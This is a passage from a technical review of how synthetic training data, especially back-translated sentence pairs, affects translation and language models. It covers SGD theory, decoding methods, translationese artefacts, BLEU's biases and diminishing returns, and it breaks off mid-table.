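### The same floor in step-by-step training

Dohmatob and colleagues analyse the final solution of a regression problem, but neural networks learn through many small updates, each based on a few examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, asked whether the floor remains under SGD. They kept the linear model with shared inputs and analysed a single pass through the shuffled data, with updates that shrink over time. Their upper bound on the error is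 a sum of four terms.

- **Bias** is what remains of the error in the starting weights. It shrinks as training goes on.
- **Variance** comes from the noise in the labels. It is proportional to the average noise of the two sources, weighted by their shares.
- **Fluctuation** comes from the random order of real and synthetic examples, which move the weights in different directions. It is proportional to p times the squared mismatch.
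- **Drift** is the steady movement of the weights towards the generator's rule.

Variance and fluctuation both shrink as the number of examples grows, provided that the number of input directions the model can learn from grows more slowly. Drift behaves differently:

$$\text{drift} = p^2\left\|\Big(I - \prod_{t}(I-\gamma_t H)\Big)\delta\right\|_H^2$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the step size of update t, and H describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Before training, the product equals the identity matrix I and the drift is zero. Each update shrinks the product, and as it approaches zero, the drift rises toward $p^2\|\delta\|_H^2$, the same floor as before. The model therefore learns the generator's mistakes at the same rate as its starting weights lose influence.

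Li and Zou also proved a lower bound, since the true error might be far below the upper bound and the damage therefore avoidable. The lower bound's main term combines what is left of the starting error with the same drift towards the generator. As the amount of data grows with p fixed, both bounds approach $p^2\|\delta\|_H^2$, up to constant factors. Averaging the weights over the whole run, a common way to make SGD more stable, does not remove this error. In their analysis, only training on all the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards removed it.

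They also found that the floor rises with model size, because a larger model can fit more of the mismatch. Dohmatob and colleagues found the same for large mismatches, except that very large models, with more parameters than training examples, can become more robust again.

### Li and Zou's experiments

In simulated regression with 5,000 features and 50,000 examples, the error rose roughly in proportion to p², as the theory predicts. Li and Zou's test on CIFAR10, a standard collection of photographs, also matches the theory's assumptions well, because the inputs were the same and only the labels differed. A small, briefly trained network supplied the synthetic labels. As the data grew, the loss of models trained on the mixture levelled off, at a higher value when the synthetic share was larger.

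Li and Zou's language model test is closer to the way developers use synthetic data. They had DistilGPT-2, a small model, continue passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept only the continuations. They then trained models with 16.1 million parameters on up to 393 million tokens, with synthetic shares of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. At all three nonzero shares, the loss on held-out real text stayed above that of the model trained only on real text, and the gap was especially large at high shares. At a share of 0.9, models with 30.0 and 51.1 million parameters had a wider gap at small and medium training lengths.

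These results agree with the theory but are weaker evidence for it than the regression results, because the total number of tokens was fixed and a higher synthetic share also meant less real data. At p = 0.9, the longest run trained on about 39 million real tokens, against 393 million in the run it was compared with. The test shows that a synthetic token is less useful than a real one, but it doesn't show whether a developer with only 39 million real tokens would benefit from adding 354 million synthetic ones.

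The generator's settings also made the mismatch large. DistilGPT-2 wrote the text at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more frequent than the model's own probabilities imply. The inputs were also no longer shared, because a language model uses the generated words both as answers and as context for the words that follow. Much larger pretraining experiments give mixed support. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found the predicted pattern for generated textbooks but no degradation for rephrased web pages.

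### Back-translation and wrong outputs

In this theory, real and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but the generator gets the outputs wrong. In back-translation, the outputs are human sentences and a machine generates the inputs, so the formula doesn't apply directly. Back-translated data can still bias a translation model through wrong outputs, unnatural inputs, and fewer updates on real data, and these problems have different remedies.

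Wrong outputs are most common in forward translation, where a model translates source-language text and its translations become the answers. In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) compared this method with back-translation, starting from 35.8 million real French–English pairs. Four native English speakers rated the fluency of the resulting translations from 1 to 5. On sentences originally written in French, the translator trained on real data alone scored 3.87. Adding back-translation raised the score to 4.05, while adding forward translation lowered it to 3.60. The raters agreed with each other only weakly, but the differences are statistically significant.

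Forward translation also depends more on the generator's quality. Bogoychev and Sennrich generated synthetic data for Estonian and Finnish with a weaker and a stronger model, then compared the English translation models trained on each.

| Language and method | Improvement in the generator (BLEU) | Improvement in the final translator (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian, forward translation | 2 | 3.2 |
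| Estonian, back-translation | 6 | 4.7 |
| Finnish, forward translation | 6 | 2.0 |
| Finnish, back-translation | 9 | 1.1 |

Each point of improvement in the generator improved the final translator two to three times as much with forward translation as with back-translation. This comparison is rough because the two generators translate in opposite directions and BLEU scores in different languages are not on the same scale.

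Wrong outputs occur in back-translation too, even though people wrote every target sentence. A correct German sentence becomes a wrong answer if the English paired with it means something else. Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, showed this by rewriting the training loss. The ideal loss takes each target sentence e and averages over the source sentences f that could really correspond to it, with probabilities Pr(f | e). Back-translation replaces these with the generator's probabilities, q(f | e), and the two losses agree only if q matches the true probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a translator trained only on back-translated pairs learns

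$$p(e \mid f) = \frac{\Pr(e)\,q(f \mid e)}{\sum_{e'} \Pr(e')\,q(f \mid e')}$$

The reverse model's mistake in the fairness sentence, translating "zugrunde liegen" (to underlie) as "based on", illustrates this. Suppose that German sentences with "zugrunde liegen" are as common as sentences with "beruhen auf" (to be based on), and that the reverse model always translates "beruhen auf" correctly but translates "zugrunde liegen" as "based on" one time in five. Then for every five synthetic pairs that correctly match "based on" with "beruhen auf", one wrongly matches it with "zugrunde liegen". A translator trained only on these pairs gives the wrong German a probability of 1/6, or 17 percent. If the real pairs never contain this mistake, the probability is 9 percent at a 1:1 ratio of real to synthetic pairs, 14 percent at 1:4 and 15 percent at 1:10.

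The translator would still choose the correct German in each of these cases, because it remains the most probable translation. This may be one reason back-translation works despite many errors in the synthetic text. An error shows up in the output only if the generator makes it so often that the wrong pairing becomes the most probable, or if the translator has little other evidence.

Other errors are harder to offset with correct examples. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, traced two kinds of hallucination to particular patterns of noise in the training pairs: fluent output unrelated to the source, and output that repeats the same phrase over and over. They also found that back-translation can amplify hallucinations.

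*Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation* (2019) warns that the reverse model's errors do the most harm when there is much more synthetic than real data. But the evidence it cites includes the two 2018 experiments on ratios, so the warning doesn't independently confirm their results.

### Unnatural inputs

Even a correct machine translation differs from a sentence that a person would write. A translation model trained on machine-made inputs learns to translate that kind of text, and may do worse on ordinary sentences. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Data Gap between Training and Inference*, measured this with models trained only on synthetic pairs (a synthetic share of 1). For comparison, they trained other models on real pairs, using so few that both kinds scored about the same on the full test sets. They then split the test sentences by whether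 the input had been written in the source language or translated into it.

| Training data | BLEU, natural input | BLEU, translated input |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 33.1 | 33.2 |
| Back-translated pairs only | 28.7 | 36.8 |

The scores are averages over six translation directions. The translators trained on synthetic data did better on translated input and much worse on natural input, which users will normally give them.

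He and colleagues attribute part of this to style. When they replaced the natural German sentences in the German-to-English test with German that Google Translate had produced from the English references, the gap between the two translators shrank from 6.3 to 2.8 BLEU points. The rest may come from content. Back-translated German starts as English text, so it covers topics common in English-language news. One translator turned a sentence about German coal plants into a sentence about coal plants in the U.S. Machine-made inputs can therefore bias the facts in a translator's output as well as its style, even when people wrote all of its training answers.

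The difference between the inputs can also limit the damage, because a neural network that recognises machine-made inputs can learn to treat them separately. Linear regression has a single set of weights, so it has to compromise between the two sources. Bogoychev and Sennrich trained a French–English translator on a mixture of forward- and back-translated pairs, and had it predict which language each pair was originally written in, which amounts to telling human French inputs from machine-made ones. It was right for 83 percent of its training sentences, though some of that accuracy may have come from differences in topic, since French and English newspapers cover different subjects.

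Graça and colleagues measured how much wrong pairings and unnatural inputs together harmed a Transformer trained on 1 million real German–English pairs and 4.9 million additional pairs. They compared two versions of the additional pairs, one with human German and one with German that a reverse model had produced with beam search. The English side was identical in both, so the topics and target translations were the same.

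| German side of the 4.9 million pairs | BLEU, 2015 | BLEU, 2017 | BLEU, 2018 | Perplexity, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 32.6 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 4.50 |
| Machine-made | 30.9 | 31.9 | 40.1 | 5.77 |

At a synthetic share of 0.83, machine-made inputs lowered scores by 1.6 to 1.7 points on two test sets and did not lower them on the third. This drop is moderate, and much smaller than the one Fadaee and Monz saw at 1:10. Their comparison of human and machine-made pairs at 1:1 also suggests that the mismatch is small when the reverse model is good. Machine-made inputs made the perplexity of Graça and colleagues' translator on held-out text much worse, but perplexity is an unreliable guide to BLEU. Changing how the reverse model generated its sentences improved perplexity to 5.31 but lowered BLEU to 30.4.

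### Fewer updates on real data

If the total amount of training is fixed, every synthetic example takes the place of a real one. At a real-to-synthetic ratio of 1:10, a batch of 64 pairs has about six real pairs on average. Because the synthetic pairs are imperfect, the translator gets less practice on whatever only the real pairs contain, such as naturally written inputs and correct translations of words that the reverse model gets wrong.

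A shortage of updates on real data is easy to confuse with the bias in the mixed loss, because both grow with the synthetic share. Longer training on the same mixture can make up for the shortage, but it leaves the mixing proportion p unchanged, so the model still converges to the biased solution. A gap that closes with longer training was probably due to too few real updates, while one that remains suggests a mismatch between the real and synthetic data. In Li and Zou's main language model comparison, the gap remained at every length they tried, up to 24,000 updates.

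A shortage of real updates also can't explain why the 1:10 translator's perplexity on held-out text rose, because a shortage would only slow the improvement. Drift could cause a rise because it builds up during training, but it does so gradually and levels off at the floor. The synthetic share at 1:10 is also only slightly higher than at 1:4, where the same network reached its best score.

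## Artefacts in generated text and how evaluation treats them

A translation model trained mostly on synthetic data picks up the patterns of the model that generated it. Some of these patterns come from what the generator has learned, and others from the decoding method, which turns its probabilities into sentences. Changing only the decoding method can triple the benefit of back-translation. BLEU does not detect some of the resulting artefacts in the final translator, and a few of them even raise the BLEU score.

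### Five ways to generate a sentence

A translation model writes one token at a time, and a decoding method picks each token using the model's probabilities. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* compares five methods:

- Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step.
- Beam search keeps several partial sentences (five in this study), extends all of them, and again keeps the five with the highest total probability.
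- Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability.
- Top-10 sampling also draws at random, but only from the ten most probable tokens.
- Beam search with added noise damages the beam output. It deletes some words, replaces others with a blank (each with probability 0.1), and shuffles words over distances of up to three positions.

Greedy and beam search both look for the most probable sentence, but greedy search can miss it. Suppose the model gives "These" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Those" 0.4. If the best continuation of "These" has a probability of 0.4 and the best continuation of "Those" has 0.9, greedy search picks "These" and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.20. Beam search keeps both openings and finds the sentence with a probability of 0.36.

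The paper prints four of the five versions of the German sentence about fairness, leaving out the greedy one. All four end in "the political debate", a phrase the table omits.

| Method | English version |
|---|---|
| Human translator | These competing principles of fairness underlie not only … |
| Beam search | These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on … |
| Sampling | Mr President, these contradictory interpretations of fairness are not based solely on … |
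| Top-10 sampling | Those conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely at the heart of … |
| Beam search with noise | conflicting (blank) interpretations (blank) are of not (blank) based on … |

Only the top-10 version keeps the relation in the German sentence, where the debate rests on the interpretations. The sampled version opens with "Mr President", which is not in the German. The model probably learned this opening from the real training pairs, which include proceedings of the European Parliament, where many speeches begin this way. The noise blanked out "These", "fairness" and "solely", leaving a sentence without its topic.

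The researchers added 24 million synthetic pairs from each method to 5.2 million real English–German pairs. They drew the real pairs more often than the synthetic ones, and this oversampling matters most for greedy and beam output. The BLEU scores below are averages over five years of news test sets. The perplexities come from the simple language model that scored the English text on its own.

| Synthetic English | BLEU of the final translator | Perplexity of the English text |
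|---|---|---|
| None (real pairs only) | 31.0 | 75 |
| Beam search | 31.8 | 72 |
| Greedy search | 32.0 | not measured |
| Top-10 sampling | 32.9 | 87 |
| Beam search with noise | 33.4 | 2,824 |
| Sampling | 33.5 | 500 |

The two kinds of text that scored worst on perplexity produced the best translation models. Sampling added 2.5 points to the real-only score, and beam search added 0.8. The sampled text in this table may be somewhat worse than the sampled text in the main experiment, because the researchers trained the reverse model for the perplexity test on only 640,000 pairs.

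### Why regular text teaches little

Beam search exaggerates a model's preferences between words. Suppose human translators render the German "groß" as "big" 60 percent of the time and "large" 40 percent of the time, and the reverse model has learned these proportions exactly. Unless the context favours "large", beam search produces "big" every time. The training data for the final English–German translator then pairs "large" with "groß" only in the real examples. With sampling, about 40 percent of the synthetic pairs containing "groß" also use "large".

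This regularity also makes the data easy to fit, which is why the translator's training perplexity on beam output fell so quickly. A perplexity below 2 means that the translator gave the correct German token a probability above one half on average. Highly predictable tokens have little effect on training, because the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's current probability. The gradient is a tenth as large at a probability of 0.95 as at 0.5. Beam output can therefore fill most of a batch but contribute a much smaller share of the learning.

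The outside language model barely detects the problem because its input is only the English, and the relevant regularity is in the relationship between the English and the German.

Difficulty alone doesn't make data useful, though. The researchers found that translators trained on harder-to-fit synthetic data tended to be better, except with sampling. Sampled pairs were harder to fit than real pairs, partly because some sampled words correspond to nothing in the German. Sampling still had the highest average score, but it only narrowly beat noised beam output, which was easier to fit than real pairs. The researchers conjecture that varied and damaged inputs make a translator robust to the substitutions and reorderings in natural text. Bogoychev and Sennrich cite another explanation, that noise lets a translator tell synthetic pairs from real ones and so avoid learning the synthetic pairs'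 biases. Tagging synthetic data relies on the same idea.

In *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Burchell, Birch and Heafield (2022) later found a similar order with smaller datasets of 202,000 real Turkish–English pairs and 3.97 million Icelandic–English ones. They also tested nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability. Training on its output gave the best translation models in nearly every case, with pure sampling close behind. The nucleus set had nine million pairs, made from three versions of each of 3 million sentences. Beam search on nine million different sentences often did worse, so the size of the set doesn't explain the advantage.

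### The reversal with 80,000 real pairs

Sampling needs a reasonably good reverse model. To test this, *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* cut its real data to 640,000 and then to 80,000 pairs and trained new reverse models on these smaller sets.

| Real pairs | BLEU of the reverse model | Better source of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 million | 28.3 | Sampling |
| 640,000 | 24.3 | Sampling |
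| 80,000 | 13.5 | Beam search |

A weak model spreads more of its probability over wrong words, and sampling picks those words in proportion to their probability. If a model puts 98 percent of its probability on acceptable words at every step, a sampled sentence of 20 words has a 67 percent chance of containing no error. At 90 percent, the chance is 12 percent. Beam search avoids many of these errors because the remaining probability is usually split among the wrong words, so none of them is the most probable choice.

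With only 80,000 sentence pairs, most of the variety that sampling adds is mistakes, while beam search output still contains some correct translations. For English and German, sampling overtook beam search somewhere between 80,000 and 640,000 pairs. The success of nucleus sampling with 202,000 Turkish pairs suggests that the change may come near the lower end of that range, but the languages and amounts of synthetic data differ.

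### Lost words, invented words and literal translations

Decoding methods that look for the most probable sentence tend to remove rare words. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, measured this by training Spanish-to-English translators on about 1.5 million English–Spanish sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then having them translate the same Spanish sentences. The original English contained 113,692 different words, the Transformer's translation 40,629, and the recurrent network's 27,349, although both models could produce every word in the original.

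Vanmassenhove and colleagues then trained new translation models on the machine-generated English in place of the original. The Transformer scored 39.3 BLEU into Spanish, against 39.5 with the human English, and 36.3 into French, against 36.0. BLEU hardly changed even though nearly two thirds of the English vocabulary had disappeared in the Spanish experiment. One likely reason is that each missing word is rare and so affects few test sentences, and the test sentences came from the same parliamentary corpus. The recurrent networks did somewhat worse, losing 0.8 points into French and 1.6 into Spanish.

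Those networks treated each word as a unit, whereas most systems split rare words into pieces and can reassemble them. Rare words still make up less of their output than of human text. In *Machine Translationese* (2021), Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam used word pieces and measured the share of text made up of words outside the 2,000 most frequent. It was 12.1 percent in the original English and 10.7 percent in a Transformer's translation from French. For French, it was 13.6 percent in the original and 11.8 percent in the translation from English.

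Sampling has the opposite fault of producing too many different words. When Burchell and colleagues translated Icelandic into English, the beam output contained 410,000 different words, the nucleus output 5.6 million, and the purely sampled output 12 million. Many of the extra words don't exist in the training data, because a model that builds words from pieces can produce nonsense words.

Back-translation can remove a word from the training data entirely. In *Adaptation of Machine Translation Models with Back-translated Data using Transductive Data Selection*, Poncelas, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Way (2019) wanted to fine-tune a German–English translator on the training pairs most similar to its test sentences. One test sentence mentions a "Hüpfburg", a bouncy castle. The word occurs 18 times in the real German data and never in the back-translated version of the same data. The reverse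 model had instead written "bouncer", copied from the English, or "bounmit", which isn't a word in either language. A translator trained only on the synthetic pairs would never see "Hüpfburg".

The generator can also replace several specific words with one general word. Poncelas and colleagues found that the machine-generated German used "Proben", which can mean samples or rehearsals, where the real data had more precise compounds such as "Messwasser" (a water sample). One translation model, adapted on sentence pairs they selected using the machine-generated German side, translated "Probenraum", a rehearsal room, as "sample room". Another, adapted on pairs they selected using the human-written English side, translated it correctly.

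Literal translation is a milder artefact, and sometimes an improvement. One real pair matches "10 %!" with "one tenth!", for which the reverse model produced the literal "ein Zehntel!". In another real pair, the German sentence is about a man being married with two children, but the English one is about a career on stage and television. The reverse model translated the English accurately. Automatically collected real data contains such mismatches, so replacing a human source sentence with a machine-made one can correct a pair as well as damage it.

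### Machine-made sources and machine-made targets

In back-translation, "bounmit" appears only in the input, so the translator never learns to write it, but it would learn to with forward translation. This is one possible reason why machine-made answers helped less than machine-made inputs in the comparison by Fadaee and Monz.

Bogoychev and Sennrich found that forward translation and back-translation differ in noise, domain and translationese (the distinctive style of translated text). Noise is the generator's errors, which do more harm in the target text than in the source text. Domain is subject matter, which varies by language. French newspapers, for example, cover Quebec's local elections and English ones don't. Forward translation starts from source-language text, so it adapts a translation model to the topics its users will probably submit, while back-translation adapts it to topics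 in the target language.

Translationese is the style of translated text. Human and machine translators tend to simplify and to keep the word order and phrasing of the source. To separate style from domain, Bogoychev and Sennrich trained one language model on English news and another on French news machine-translated into English. They then measured each model's perplexity on three kinds of English text.

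| English test text | Model trained on English news | Model trained on translated French news |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 101.9 | 118.7 |
| Written in English, translated into French by people and back by machine | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| Written in French, translated by machine | 102.3 | 94.4 |

The text in the middle row has English topics and a translated style. The two models nearly tie on it, which suggests that topic and style both matter and roughly cancel out here. If only topics mattered, the model trained on English news should have kept most of its 17-point lead, and if only style mattered, the other model should have won.

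Large language models still produce translationese, although they train on enormous amounts of natural text. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three expert translators mark unnatural passages in machine translations from English into Chinese and from German into English. These passages made up over a fifth of the text in 43 percent of GPT-4's translated documents. The figure fell to 25 percent when GPT-4 polished its own translations, so the model could write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

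Li and colleagues suspected that models learn translationese from the examples used to train them to translate. They sampled 500 training pairs per language direction from a widely used set made up mainly of human translations from older benchmarks. Experts found translationese in more than a fifth of the text in 40 percent of the English–Chinese examples and 34 percent of the German–English ones, so this artefact is common in real data too.

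They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on three versions of the same training pairs. The results below are for English-to-Chinese translation. COMET-QE is a neural network's estimate of translation quality, made without a reference translation. Rank is the average place experts gave each system among the three, where 1 is best.

| Target side of the training pairs | Perplexity of the output | COMET-QE | Expert rank |
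|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 103.3 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's own translations | 104.9 | 81.5 | 2.2 |
| Human translations polished by GPT-4 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 1.4 |

GPT-4 wrote the training answers in the last two rows, but only polishing made the final model clearly more natural. The German–English experiment gave a similar result, with expert ranks of 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7. So a synthetic target can be better than a human one, and the generator's task affects which artefacts it leaves.

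Low perplexity is a good sign here because users read the output, so it should resemble natural language. It was a bad sign for back-translated sources, which are used only for training and should be as varied as the inputs users will write. Even in output, low perplexity can reflect bland wording as well as natural wording, so the experts' ranking is stronger evidence.

### What BLEU rewards and what it misses

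For years, translation competitions used each set of test sentences in both directions. A French-to-English test therefore contained some sentences originally written in French, whose English references were translationese, and others originally written in English, whose French inputs were translationese.

Bogoychev and Sennrich separated the two groups. For sentences originally written in French, as a user's would be, the table lists their fluency ratings, adequacy ratings (how much of the meaning survives) on the same scale, and BLEU averaged over six test sets.

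| Training data | BLEU | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 37.3 | 3.87 | 4.18 |
| Plus back-translation | 36.0 | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| Plus forward translation | 38.0 | 3.60 | 4.10 |

The order by BLEU is the reverse of the order by fluency, and the differences in adequacy are not statistically significant. On sentences originally written in English, back-translation raised BLEU by more than 4 points and forward translation lowered it, which matches the raters' judgments.

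In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), Edunov, Ott and colleagues, some of whom had compared the decoding methods, found the same conflict on a larger scale. They compared translation systems trained with and without back-translated data and had professional translators rate the output. The table shows the change due to back-translation. The human ratings are in standardised units, which correct for some raters being stricter than others.

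| Direction | Natural input: BLEU | Natural input: human rating | Translated input: BLEU | Translated input: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German–English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
| English–Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian–English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

Back-translation improves BLEU scores almost only when the input is itself a translation. Professional translators preferred the output of systems trained with back-translation in every case, and their preference was at least as strong for natural input as for translated input.

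Any resemblance between translated test inputs and synthetic training data explains little of the 6 to 10 point BLEU gains from back-translation. Edunov and colleagues tested this by having people translate the natural test inputs into the other language and back, which changed their style but kept their content. Scores rose for models trained with and without back-translated data, and those trained with it gained only 0.3 to 0.9 points more.

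Edunov and colleagues translated 76 million English sentences into German with two systems, one trained with back-translation and one without, and trained a language model on each set of output. The two language models predicted human-translated German about equally well; their perplexities were 36.8 with back-translation and 37.2 without. On text originally written in German, the perplexities were 57.4 and 82.2. Back-translation had therefore made the output much more like natural German but no closer to translated German. BLEU does not reward that improvement when the input is natural text, because the reference is then translationese.

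Several other metrics fail in the same way because they also compare the output with a translationese reference. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, METEOR also accepts synonyms, and BERTScore compares words through a neural network's representations of them. None of them showed the English–German improvement on natural inputs that the professionals saw. Edunov and colleagues recommend adding a language model's perplexity to BLEU as a measure of fluency. Perplexity was lower with back-translation in all four directions.

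Changing the references is another remedy. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase the reference translations as heavily as possible without changing their meaning. Human raters scored the adequacy of an English–German system trained on real pairs at 84.5 out of 100, and that of a system also trained on back-translated data at 87.8. With the standard references, the systems' BLEU scores were in the wrong order, at 39.4 and 37.9. With the paraphrased references, the scores were 12.5 and 12.9, in the same order as the human ratings.

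A difference of 0.4 points would be weak evidence alone, but paraphrasing the references also raised the agreement between BLEU's ranking of 22 competition systems and the human ranking from 0.72 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. BLEU scores against paraphrased references are so low because paraphrasing removes easy matches. In one leading system's output, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as the magnitude of an earthquake.

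Learned metrics show a larger gap between the decoding methods than BLEU does. COMET, a learned metric, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the source, the translation and a reference. In the experiments of Burchell and colleagues, the standard beam-search data raised BLEU by 2.24 points on average and nucleus sampling raised it by 2.88, about 30 percent more. The COMET gains were 0.026 and 0.078, so nucleus sampling helped three times as much by that measure. They did not have people rate the translations, so it is unclear which estimate is more accurate.

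These biases affect how far one can trust the results on different shares of synthetic data. He and colleagues found that translation models trained only on back-translated pairs scored much worse on natural input, but they measured this with BLEU, so part of the gap may come from the references. Fadaee and Monz tested their ratios on news test sets that mixed natural and translated inputs, so their gains at 1:1 and 1:4 are exaggerated for some sentences and understated for others. The same bias can't explain the drop of nearly 7 points at 1:10, because these test sets usually favour back-translation.

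## Why more synthetic data helps less and less

The collapse that Fadaee and Monz measured at 1:10 is unusual. More often, each addition of synthetic data helps less than the last, until adding more makes almost no difference.

McNamee and Duh (2023), in *An Extensive Exploration of Back-Translation in 60 Languages*, trained Transformers to translate into English from Bengali, Farsi, Hausa, Kazakh, Marathi and Panjabi. They added between 500,000 and 14 million back-translated sentences to the real pairs. Even 500,000 helped noticeably. Scores were highest with 4, 7, 10 and 14 million, and differed little among those four amounts. Panjabi had only 326,000 real pairs, so its largest training set was about 98 percent synthetic, yet the translator still scored close to its best.

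Bathla and colleagues saw the same pattern with far less data. They trained their small language model on 1,000 real English–Odia pairs and varied the amount of single-language text. The scores below are for translation into Odia, measured with XCOMET-XXL, a neural metric that estimates quality from 0 to 100.

| Single-language sentences, per language | Score | Gain per 10,000 added sentences |
|---|---|---|
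| 0 | 42.1 | — |
| 20,000 | 61.0 | 9.5 |
| 40,000 | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| 80,000 | 67.9 | 0.4 |

At every size, training used four updates on synthetic pairs for each update on real ones, so only the number of different sentences changed. A rising synthetic share therefore doesn't explain this slowdown.

### Diminishing returns with a perfect generator

Some of the slowdown would happen even if the generator made no mistakes. In the regression formula above, adding as much synthetic data as real data removes half of the estimation error, adding four times as much removes 80 percent, and adding ten times as much removes 91 percent.

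Adding more real data also helps less and less. In one series of models trained only on real data in *Investigating Backtranslation in Neural Machine Translation*, going from 1 million to 1.5 million pairs added 0.7 BLEU points, while going from 3 million to 3.5 million added less than 0.1.

For the same reason, a translation model that starts with many real sentence pairs gains less from synthetic ones. McNamee and Duh added 7 million back-translated sentences for each of 60 languages and found that translation improved in all of them, but by very different amounts.

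| Real pairs | Typical gain (BLEU) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 1 to 2 | 4% |
| 1 to 10 million | about 5 | 23% |
| Less than 1 million | about 8 | 70% |

Hebrew, with 33 million real pairs, went from 44.0 to 45.4. Gujarati, with 410,000, went from 14.6 to 29.4.

### What the generator can pass on

Synthetic data is also limited by the model that generates it. Adding more back-translated pairs gives the training set more human sentences, but it doesn't add to what the generator has learned about how the two languages correspond.

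*Investigating Backtranslation in Neural Machine Translation* shows this limit in a series of German-to-English translators trained only on synthetic pairs from the reverse model described earlier. For comparison, the researchers trained a second series on the same English sentences with their original German. Coverage in the table is the percentage of words in the test set that were in the translator's vocabulary.

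| Pairs | BLEU, real | BLEU, synthetic | Coverage, real | Coverage, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 22.96 | 22.90 | 66.4 | 60.8 |
| 1.5 million | 23.68 | 23.47 | 66.4 | 60.9 |
| 2 million | 23.89 | 23.63 | 66.4 | 61.0 |
| 2.5 million | 24.01 | 23.74 | 66.4 | 61.0 |
| 3 million | 24.40 | 23.33 | 66.5 | 61.0 |
| 3.5 million | 24.46 | 23.63 | 66.6 | 61.0 |

With 1 million pairs, real and synthetic data work almost equally well. After 2 million, the score with synthetic data levels off at around 23.6 while the score with real data keeps rising, and the gap grows to about a point.

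The coverage figures suggest that more synthetic data helped less and less because it repeated the same German words. The reverse model had a fixed vocabulary of whole words, and it copied the English word when it had no German one. The German words it produced also matched the test set less well than the 50,000 most frequent words of human German.

Even so, every synthetic-only translator beat the score of 22.78 from the translator trained on the same million real pairs as the generator. The synthetic-only translators probably did better because they had new human-written English to learn from.

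A generator that builds words from pieces is less strictly limited to the words in its training data. McNamee and Duh measured the share of words in their test sets that never occurred in the training data. On the foreign-language side, back-translation lowered this share from 10 percent to 7.5 percent on average, so the reverse models had assembled words they had never seen. On the English side, where people wrote the added text, the share fell from 4.5 percent to 1.5 percent.

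Their Kazakh translator learned to translate the name Vasco da Gama from very little evidence. The name never appeared in its real training pairs, in either language. It appeared eight times in the added English text, and the reverse model spelled it correctly in Kazakh only once and partly correctly a few times.

More real pairs raise the limit, because they improve both the generator and the final translator. When Bathla and colleagues started with 10,000 real pairs instead of 1,000, the score with 80,000 single-language sentences rose from 67.9 to 74.2.

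### New target text and difficult words

In back-translation, most of the new information is in the human target sentences. To look for its effect, Sennrich and colleagues checked whether their translation models produced natural German words when they built words from pieces that never occurred as whole words in the real training pairs. They counted a word as natural if it appeared in a large collection of German text, and a native speaker judged a sample of the rest. By this measure, 75 percent of the new words were natural when the model had trained only on real pairs, and 83 percent when it had also trained on synthetic ones.

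Fadaee and Monz measured which words benefit most from synthetic data. They trained one German–English translator on real pairs and another on real and synthetic pairs, then calculated each target token's average loss under both. For most tokens, the loss was slightly higher with the synthetic data. It fell most for the tokens that the first translator had predicted worst, and most of these were infrequent. The 10,000 least frequent tokens in the vocabulary benefited most.

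They compare this effect to smoothing, an older technique that takes a little probability from frequent words and gives it to rare ones. The effect also helps explain the plateau. A randomly chosen sentence consists mainly of common words, which a translation model trained on millions of real pairs already predicts well, so the model learns little from most of each additional sentence.

With fewer real pairs, the translation of common words can still improve. McNamee and Duh found that, across 60 languages, back-translation improved the translation of both words missing from the real pairs and words that occurred more than 1,000 times. The frequent words contributed most to the BLEU gains.

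### Sampling sentences with difficult words

If the benefit is concentrated in difficult words, it makes sense to choose sentences that contain them. Fadaee and Monz did this as follows:

1. Train a translator on the real pairs and calculate the average loss of every target token over all its occurrences.
2. Put every token with an average loss above 5 on a list of difficult tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 5 means that the translator gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 150.
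3. Draw a random sentence from the single-language text.
4. Keep the sentence if it contains at least one token from the list, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough sentences, then back-translate them and train on the mixture.

They also tried two variants. The simpler one ignores the loss and treats any token that occurs fewer than 5,000 times as difficult. The other considers context, because a word can be easy in one sense and hard in another. For example, "rock" was difficult in "Rock and Roll Hall of Fame", where it refers to music, but not in its more common sense of stone. This variant keeps a sentence only if the words around the difficult token resemble those in a passage that the translator had predicted badly. It measures this resemblance by comparing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways.

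The table shows the average BLEU score over four German-to-English test sets, always with as many synthetic pairs as real ones.

| Sentences chosen for back-translation | BLEU |
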